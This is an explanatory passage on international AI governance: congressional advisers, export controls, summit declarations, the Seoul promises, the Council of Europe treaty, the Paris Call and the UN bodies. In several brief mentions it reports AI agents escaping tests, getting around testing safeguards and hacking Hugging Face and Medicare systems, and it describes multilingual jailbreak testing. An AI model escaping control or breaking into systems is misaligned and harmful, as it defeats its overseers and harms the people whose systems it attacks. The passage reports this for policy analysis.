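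Congress used to have such advisers. The Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972, employed scientists and engineers to study technical questions for committees of both parties. The office produced about 750 reports. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so. A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. Allowing for inflation, that is roughly a quarter of the increase that BIS wanted for enforcement. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

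A revived office would have to work faster than the original, whose major studies often took more than a year. By then a frontier model is out of date. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is a better template for routine questions. Its advisers interview researchers, companies and officials, and condense what they learn into briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review before publication. Either kind of office could explain to a committee what a jailbreak is, which experiments would settle the argument between Sacks and Anthropic, and which witness would know the answer, though neither could test Fable itself. Schaake wants parliaments to have a similar expert service.

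### Fast orders and slow answers

In some emergencies, ninety minutes would be about right. Suppose the Amazon researchers had found a universal jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos can do, and criminals had begun to use it against hospitals. No government should spend months on public consultation before acting, and publishing the evidence might teach the method to more attackers. This is the case for letting the executive act alone, and legislators who want a say in every decision should take it seriously.

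It does not justify much of what happened in June. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the administration's "fastest and least answerable instrument", and only the speed was useful. Lutnick could have stated the danger in the letter, in a classified annex if necessary, without delaying it. Other developers still don't know what kind of jailbreak would lead the government to restrict their own models, so they can't take precautions against it. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that Congress has written into law.

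An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would be just as quick, but the commerce secretary would have to be ready to defend his finding of catastrophic risk at a hearing. He might have managed that if Sacks's account of the jailbreak was right, but he could not have if Anthropic's was. The dispute lasted 18 days and might well have ended before the hearing, but he would have known to expect one.

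Existing laws also work only on problems that resemble the ones Congress wrote them for. Export law let the government act within hours against foreigners using an American model. It would have been little help in the Hugging Face incident a month later, which involved no foreign customer, only agents that belonged to an American company running its own test.

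## What have coalitions of governments agreed on?

When the United States cut foreigners off from Fable in June 2026, the Dutch government could only explain to its parliament afterwards what had happened. A government in that position may achieve more with allies. Since 2023, governments have signed many joint texts about AI. Four summits ended in declarations, the G7 wrote a code of conduct, several governments linked their testing bodies, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty for signature. In autumn 2026, two groups of leaders called for tighter control of frontier models. Of these, only the treaty can create binding rules, and it would bind states rather than companies.

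### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | What it produced | Who declined | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Neither the US nor China | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A leaders' declaration, a wider ministerial statement and safety promises from 16 companies | China did not sign the ministerial statement | Safety, alongside innovation and inclusion |
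| Paris, February 2025 | A statement by 60 countries or organisations | The US and Britain | Access, investment, jobs and energy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration backed by more than 80 countries | Neither the US, Britain nor China | Growth and wider access to AI |

The Bletchley programme concentrated on frontier AI, as The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* reported. The United States and China both signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments also commissioned a scientific report on the risks from a team led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which still updates it.

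By the Paris summit fifteen months later, safety had become a minor subject. The Canadian Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the summit's statement, which lists six priorities. The first is access to AI for poorer countries. The second mentions safety as one of seven qualities that AI should have. In the copy published as Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, the signatories praise the earlier summits but only "note" the companies' voluntary commitments. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to promote €109 billion of AI projects in France.

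The United States and Britain refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. In *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*, Katz (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation and foreign governments that were "tightening the screws" on American companies. A British spokesperson complained that the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. Saying more about dangerous models might have persuaded Britain to sign, but would hardly have persuaded Vance.

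India organised its summit around seven themes, which it called chakras. The French AI safety group CeSIA headlined its newsletter on the event *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). The new promises developers made in New Delhi were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each announced investment plans of roughly $100 billion that week.

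CeSIA's complaint is fair about frontier risk. But most of the countries at these summits have no frontier developer, few advanced chips and many citizens whose languages the models handle badly. For Kenya or Indonesia, access is the more urgent problem, and a summit that ignored it would have lost their interest. Access and frontier risk, however, had to share the same few days and the same declaration. Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in 2027, has said it wants to return to governance.

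### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

Some of the commitments were kept. The 16 companies' safety frameworks were due before the Paris summit. Each company also had to define when a risk becomes "intolerable" and stop if it could not reduce the risk below that level, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*.

About ten of the 16 had published something by then or soon afterwards, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and published it in August. Mistral and Zhipu were among the companies that missed the date altogether.

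The companies had also promised to be open about their testing. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish its safety information. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The British government had negotiated the commitments but had no way to settle the dispute.

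Each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, so outsiders cannot reliably tell whether it has kept its promise to stop. The clearest departure from that promise came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

### The G7's code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, with the EU taking part. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The code's 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks before and after release, sharing information about incidents, protecting models against theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, and most of it is so general that developers can follow it in almost any way they like.

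Since February 2025 companies have been able to report on what they do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the scheme:

1. A company fills in a questionnaire covering subjects such as risk assessment, security, transparency and internal governance.
2. The OECD publishes the answers online.
3. Anyone can compare them with those of other companies, and the company can update them later.

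About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. The OECD doesn't verify what the companies write. If two developers both answer that they test for dangerous hacking skills before release, one may have spent three months on it and the other an afternoon, and readers will know the difference only if the developers volunteer the details.

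G7 leaders pledged closer coordination on AI at their June 2026 summit in Évian, held under France's presidency. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Much of the discussion was about access. The US government had just blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's models, and the other leaders wanted a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore their countries' access. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment.

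France then proposed a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, held two ministerial meetings on it in September and October. She told the French Senate that the United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and asked to wait for the results of its own assessment. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays Politico Europe, also quotes an unnamed White House official who was worried about needless bureaucracy and pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force. On 20 October, France could publish only a summary in its own name. It plans to try again in December.

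The G7 already has a code, a questionnaire and links to a network of testing bodies, so the official's worry has some basis. But none of these gives its members a way to tell each other quickly that a model has escaped.

### The network of testing institutes

In Seoul, 11 governments (counting the EU as one) agreed that their new AI safety institutes would share research and information. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped the word from their own names.

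The members have tested models together several times, mainly to find out whether they can trust each other's results. In an exercise led by Singapore and published in 2025, testers put harmful requests to two openly available models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also used another AI model to grade the answers, but it made enough mistakes that humans needed to check its grades.

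Another exercise that year tested whether agents would leak private data or help with fraud, and how well they could hack. Agents that could use tools behaved less safely than models had in conversation. The hacking results varied with details of the set-up, such as how many attempts the agent got.

Test methods matter for any law that depends on a test. Suppose two countries forbid the release of a model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt solves 5% of them with one attempt per task and about 40% (1 − 0.95^10) with ten. It would pass in a country that allows one attempt and fail in a country that allows ten. The network's work on common methods could prevent this.

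The network has published much less about the newest frontier models than about methods. Its members depend on developers for early access, which the network cannot demand. It also has no say over what a government does with a bad result.

### A treaty with room for exceptions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024, after negotiations that also included countries from outside Europe. The United States and Britain signed that September. Canada followed in February 2025, and BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* called the convention the first legally binding international AI treaty. By then 11 countries and the EU had signed. (Canadian Lawyer's *Canada signs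 Council of Europe AI convention to address global risks* counts 12 earlier signatories.)

Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the convention as a common legal framework for the risks that AI poses to human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. A state that ratifies it must make sure that AI use respects principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. The state must also assess and reduce risks, and consider whether to ban some uses. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to get information about it and complain to an authority. For example, if an immigration office used AI to sort visa applications, an applicant would have to be able to get enough information to challenge the decision.

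These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. Negotiators added this choice largely because the United States did not want a treaty that imposed rules on its private sector. A state could therefore ratify the convention and leave frontier developers almost as free as before.

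The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it when protecting their national security interests, although they must still respect international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition is better drafted than the EU's AI Act because it depends on what a test could do, whereas the European Commission says it can act on a test once a loss of control has affected the EU market. Testing an agent with open internet access and strong hacking skills would arguably meet the convention's condition before the agent broke into anything.

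A state that signs the convention takes on almost none of these duties until it ratifies it. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. By the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature, it had not met that threshold. American ratification would normally need 67 votes in the Senate, which has not been able to agree on a much milder domestic law.

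### What the September call asks for

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, the presidents and prime ministers of a group of mostly small and middle-sized countries published a joint statement. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had started it. The original text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders mention AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, and they make three requests:

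1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see to it that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on what exists and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

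Counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish page lists 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so it represents 20 countries. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries when the Dutch government published the statement a day later. The UN's technology envoy put the number at 32 in November.

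Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the first list, and *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026) adds South Korea to the absentees. Britain and France were pursuing their own plans. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and France was working on the G7. A day after the call, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

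The leaders ask companies, rather than parliaments, to arrange mandatory testing, which is odd because testing becomes mandatory when a legislature or regulator requires it. Many of the signatories lead governments that could introduce such a law. Australia has since announced a regulator. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister whether his country was taking the lead internationally, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to money for Bengio's research.

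Testing before deployment would not have prevented either of OpenAI's 2026 incidents, which began during internal work. The leaders describe that problem in their third paragraph but do not ask for safer tests.

The statement doesn't ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. It is also not binding, defines no thresholds and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN but wanted practical solutions, citing the urgency of the situation in *Statement* (2026). In the leaders' defence, 20 governments could not have agreed on thresholds in a few weeks, and asking for an international institution at least gave their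 diplomats something to negotiate.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron, by contrast, included AI developers in the meeting he held on 9 November, in Paris and by video link. The roughly 50 participants included heads of government, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting ended with a joint statement, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and the Dutch foreign ministry as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

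NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, which came from the Canadian prime minister's office. The six countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and all except France had also signed the September call. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations also signed. The UN envoy later spoke of 17 states and ten developers.

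Global News also names Japan among the first countries, but NTV's list does not. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi attended and stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to supervising models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Burnham also took part but was not on the first list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Macron's claim that he had "secured commitments from everyone", quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), is therefore true only if read loosely.

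The fullest account of the commitments is in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Compared with the September call, they go like this:

| | Call for Control (September) | Paris Call (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies should make testing before release mandatory and admit independent evaluators | Developers will help qualified independent experts evaluate their models; non-sensitive results will go into a public repository in a standard format |
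| Incident reports | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Signatories will strengthen early warnings, including for loss of control, and study a mechanism for international cooperation |
| Stopping a model | No specific request | Developers will set up ways to shut their models down |
| Whistleblowers | No specific request | Governments plan secure, confidential channels |
| Compensation | No specific request | Governments will clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders |
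| Legal force | None | None |

The September leaders make stronger demands on testing, at least in wording, and want an institution that can verify compliance. The Paris text covers more subjects, and its signatories include companies that can carry out part of it without waiting for a government.

Neither statement would have ensured that Australia heard of the Medicare breach sooner. Under the September call, governments would share incident reports, but the US government had no report to share because no federal law required one. The Paris signatories promise early warnings but don't set a deadline or list whom to warn.

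### Does it matter that the Paris Call has no teeth?

Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, that CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made the same complaint to Global News. He said he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". He mentioned Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where an attacker killed several people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police.

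The record of the Seoul promises supports him. Companies published documents, some of them late, and nobody could do anything about the companies that didn't publish. The French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions this time either, so it will be hard even to tell when a signatory is late.

Macron told *Les Echos* that the call is "the start of a regulation of frontier AI", and that France would promote European rules and push the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). There is some precedent for this, since the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul later became compulsory in the EU, and then in California and New York. The public repository could also be useful before any law exists. If Anthropic and OpenAI reported their test results in the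 same format, a legislator could compare them without relying on each company's description of the danger.

France, Finland and the Netherlands have promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm. All three sit in the EU Council, where national governments' reluctance helped to end the AI Liability Directive. If they mean to keep that promise, they can ask the Commission for a new proposal in 2027, and neither companies nor the US government can stop them from asking. A new proposal would give future claimants like the Lyon baker a better chance in court.

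### Scores on the four tasks

| Arrangement | Setting rules | Checking compliance | Enforcing | Answering to the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Broad principles | None | None | Public texts |
| Seoul company promises | Each company writes its own | Outsiders can see only whether a framework exists | Bad publicity | Published frameworks |
| Hiroshima code | 11 general actions | Companies describe themselves; the OECD does not verify | None | Published answers |
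| Network of institutes | Common test methods | Skilled testers without a right of access | None | Published results of joint tests |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify; loose for private companies | States must have oversight bodies and report to each other | Left to national law and courts | A right to information and complaint |
| September call | Requests to others | Independent evaluation, if companies agree | None | Public text |
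| Paris Call | Outline of a common framework | Independent evaluation and a repository, once they exist | None | Planned whistleblower channels and liability rules |

The convention scores best in the last column partly because most countries' parliaments must approve a treaty before the government can ratify it. Members of parliament can then question ministers about the exemptions, including whether the government will apply the duties to private companies. No parliament had to vote on the September call or the Paris Call, so leaders and chief executives could agree on them within weeks, and their successors can drop them just as easily.

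## What are the United Nations, China and the United States building?

The September call and the Paris Call depend on leaders who happened to agree when they signed. The United Nations, and separately China and the United States, want something more lasting. By early December 2026 their efforts had produced five things, none of which can give orders to a frontier developer: a panel of scientists, a yearly conference, a proposal for managing AI risks, a new organisation in Shanghai, and a channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents.

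### Three gaps and seven remedies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body of 39 experts in October 2023, and Schaake was one of them. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they identified three gaps in how the world governed AI:

1. Many countries had no voice. Seven countries took part in all of the seven international AI initiatives that the experts examined outside the UN, and 118 countries took part in none.
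2. The initiatives were poorly coordinated, so their rules and standards could turn out to be incompatible.
3. Nobody made sure that governments carried out what they had agreed.

The experts proposed seven remedies, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund for poorer countries. They discussed an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend one yet. Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue that same month in the non-binding Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025.

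Renata Dwan, who worked on the compact for the UN, said on the podcast Global Dispatches that AI safety had met a fair bit of pushback in the negotiations. Some developing countries suspected that rich ones would use safety concerns to keep a powerful technology from them. They wondered whether the compact would be another Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. Dwan now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss AI's risks.

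The panel and the dialogue give more countries a voice and may help with coordination. Neither makes anyone keep a promise.

### What the Scientific Panel can find out

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Guterres chose them after an open call for candidates. The General Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and do not represent their governments. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the scientific report that grew out of the Bletchley summit, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

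The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, contains the Panel's first findings. It found that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so two countries accounted for 88% of the total. The Panel also found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It concluded that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

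The members also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. They cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, that length would grow about elevenfold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. Legislators would therefore have to write rules for systems much more capable than any they had evidence about, without knowing how much more capable.

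The Panel's mandate is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can report that independent testing is missing but can't tell anyone to introduce it. UN India's *AI explained* describes the Panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The Panel has no right to inspect a developer's records or models, so it has to rely on what others publish or volunteer and is limited by the same lack of information that it describes.

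The UN's AI Panel can at least publish quickly. It had full discretion over the content of its report, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's major reports line by line. That approval makes the findings hard to disown later, but it takes time and lets governments soften them. The AI Panel also issues short briefs. In September, it published one that described in detail an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face about two months earlier. Its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

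### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as UN News (2025) explained when governments created the two bodies. All UN members can take part in the Dialogue. Its first full meeting was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded.

Guterres said later that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion on AI. That is an improvement on 2024, when the advisory body found that 118 countries were in none of the initiatives it examined. But a meeting of that size leaves little time for detail. If 150 delegations spoke for five minutes each, the speeches alone would take twelve and a half hours.

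The Dialogue dealt only with civilian AI. Guterres asked there for a pledge on child safety, wider access to computing power, closer scientific cooperation and oversight that keeps up with the technology, according to Pax Christi's *Governing AI in Geneva*. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the discussion on safe and secure AI, argues in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. She may be right, but no government or company has to follow the roadmap.

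### A first meeting in the Security Council

The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in principle order all states to make frontier developers report serious incidents. Many other members would resent the council's fifteen governments legislating for the whole world, as some did in 2004.

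The UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI gives more people access to expertise they could misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. On that reasoning, frontier AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security. AP reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the members. The Australian prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach on the same day.

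Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. His new position was slightly milder, since he seemed to accept that governments could at least talk. China's ambassador took the opposite side. The United States and China each have a veto, so the Council can't take binding action on frontier AI if either votes against it.

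Guterres that day warned the competing countries against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

### What Guterres asked for in Bridgetown

Two months later, on 23 November, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres ended it by asking UN members to agree on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include:

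- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that can't yet do these things themselves

He wants governments to finish the framework within a year. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use it to build their own systems. WAM (2026) reports that Guterres told the summit he did not assume one model would suit everyone, but wanted comparable assessments and common terms.

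Comparable assessments could save poor countries a lot of work. The Scientific Panel found that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data, citing mobile-money scams in East Africa as an example. Suppose Kenya's testers ask a model in Kiswahili for help with such a scam, and its safeguards fail in 30 of 100 attempts. If Tanzania counts failures the same way, it can use Kenya's result and spend its own money on a different test. Both governments can then cite the same figure to the developer.

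Guterres also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His call goes further than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which generally don't require a developer to report an escape that hurts nobody. As with the September call, though, governments would need to have reports before they could share them.

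Independent oversight is the most ambitious and vaguest part of the proposal. Guterres has not explained who would appoint the evaluators or how they would get access to a model that its developer does not want to share. Without national laws that grant this access, the evaluators would depend on developers' consent, as the testing institutes do now.

### Money for countries without testers

Gill said, citing the World Bank, that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A government with nobody to respond can do little with a warning about an escaped agent. The hosts' declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, therefore mainly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that countries in a region share pools of graphics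 processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models.

Guterres has proposed a global fund for this work, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, according to the Berliner Zeitung. That would be about $25 million for each of the 118 countries that the advisory body found to be outside every initiative. This amount could fund a small testing institute for several years, but it would fall far short of the cost of a frontier model. The declaration names no donors, and there was no sign that Washington or Beijing had committed to the appeal.

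In a video message, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. This could make the call's promises binding in practice. But EU law largely governs access to the French market, so Macron would have to persuade the Commission and the other member states.

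The General Assembly plans to meet on 15 December, when governments can take up the framework. Guterres leaves office about two weeks later. He intends to recommend that his successor pay special attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The successor will then decide how hard to push for a deadline that someone else set.

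### What Mottley wants for small states

Mottley made more specific demands than Guterres. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said.

The kill switch would help if a ministry in Barbados used an AI system that started leaking people's records. It would not help if an outside agent attacked the ministry, as in the Medicare breach, because the ministry would not have bought that agent and could not have set conditions on its sale. Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could refuse its terms without losing much money. Barbados would have a better chance of getting those terms if it negotiated jointly with its neighbours.

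Compensation looks more promising. Barbados could pass a law that makes developers liable to victims in the country, and the bank could sue in a local court. If the developer had no assets in Barbados, the bank could ask an American court to enforce the judgment. Most American states won't enforce a foreign fine, but they will enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a victim if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction. A small state may therefore get more from a liability law than from a regulator that can impose penalties. But the bank, like the Lyon baker, would need evidence from the developer's logs.

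Mottley also said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power, a view close to Schaake's. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, conceded that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster in the Global South.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because the whole world is represented there. China says it also supports the UN's role, but it has created another body. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, a year after China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Under the Chinese proposal, the organisation would promote practical cooperation, help developing countries catch up, and coordinate national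 rules and technical standards.

Supporters believe the organisation takes access to AI seriously. Their case is stronger because the United States cut all foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models a month before the organisation was founded. Chinese developers, by contrast, release many of their models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The Scientific Panel points out that the producer of such a model cannot revoke access to it, and that users can keep sensitive data in their own country. But others can remove the model's safeguards, and the producer has no way to notice or intervene.

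Critics suspect that China wants to shape technical standards and find customers for its companies without winning over Western governments. I think both readings are probably right, since a poorer country can benefit from an arrangement that also suits China. But Chinese rules require public chatbots to refuse many political questions, and a school in another country that adopts a Chinese model may get some of those refusals too.

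The organisation adds little to the supervision of frontier developers. Its founding agreement can bind only the states that join it, and the United States has not joined. Common technical standards would not give foreign inspectors the right to enter laboratories in Hangzhou or San Francisco. Ratification can also be slow, as it has been for the Council of Europe's AI convention.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a Brookings briefing, covered that summer's meetings. Two months later, the US and Chinese governments announced that they would talk directly.

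### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In the American account, both sides agreed to that name. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and its 26 September statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

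The difference in names may matter. Talks on "super intelligence" could focus on the most advanced models and the danger of losing control of them, while talks on AI in general could also cover American restrictions on chip exports, which China wants lifted. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

There is a good case for the channel even if the dialogue makes no progress. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in China and shuts down an Ohio hospital's appointment system. American officials trace the attack to a Chinese network and have to decide within hours whether a foreign government is behind it. The two governments could establish on a call that it was an accident, and the developer could shut the agent down, but without a call the Americans might retaliate.

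This works only if both governments know what their developers' agents are doing and are willing to answer. Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for weeks. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not become regular.

### Broad membership or quick agreement?

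The UN has the broadest membership, but most of the developers are in the United States and China. The Scientific Panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. An agreement between the two countries would therefore cover about 90% of that computing power but exclude the other 191 UN members.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | How quickly it started | Whom it can bind |
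|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts from 37 countries | 22 months from proposal to first report | Nobody |
| Global Dialogue | Any UN member | 22 months from proposal to first full meeting | Nobody |
| Guterres's framework | Any UN member that wants to use it | Not yet; he wants it by November 2027 | Nobody |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, without the United States | A year from proposal to founding | At most its member states |
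| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Announced after one summit | Nobody, unless the two governments agree on binding terms |
| Security Council | 15 governments, five with a veto | Could act within days | All UN members |

The talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it is to get a binding agreement when every country has to consent. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, raised the problem in 2013. Governments began to discuss it in Geneva the following year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particularly inhumane weapons. The governments decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

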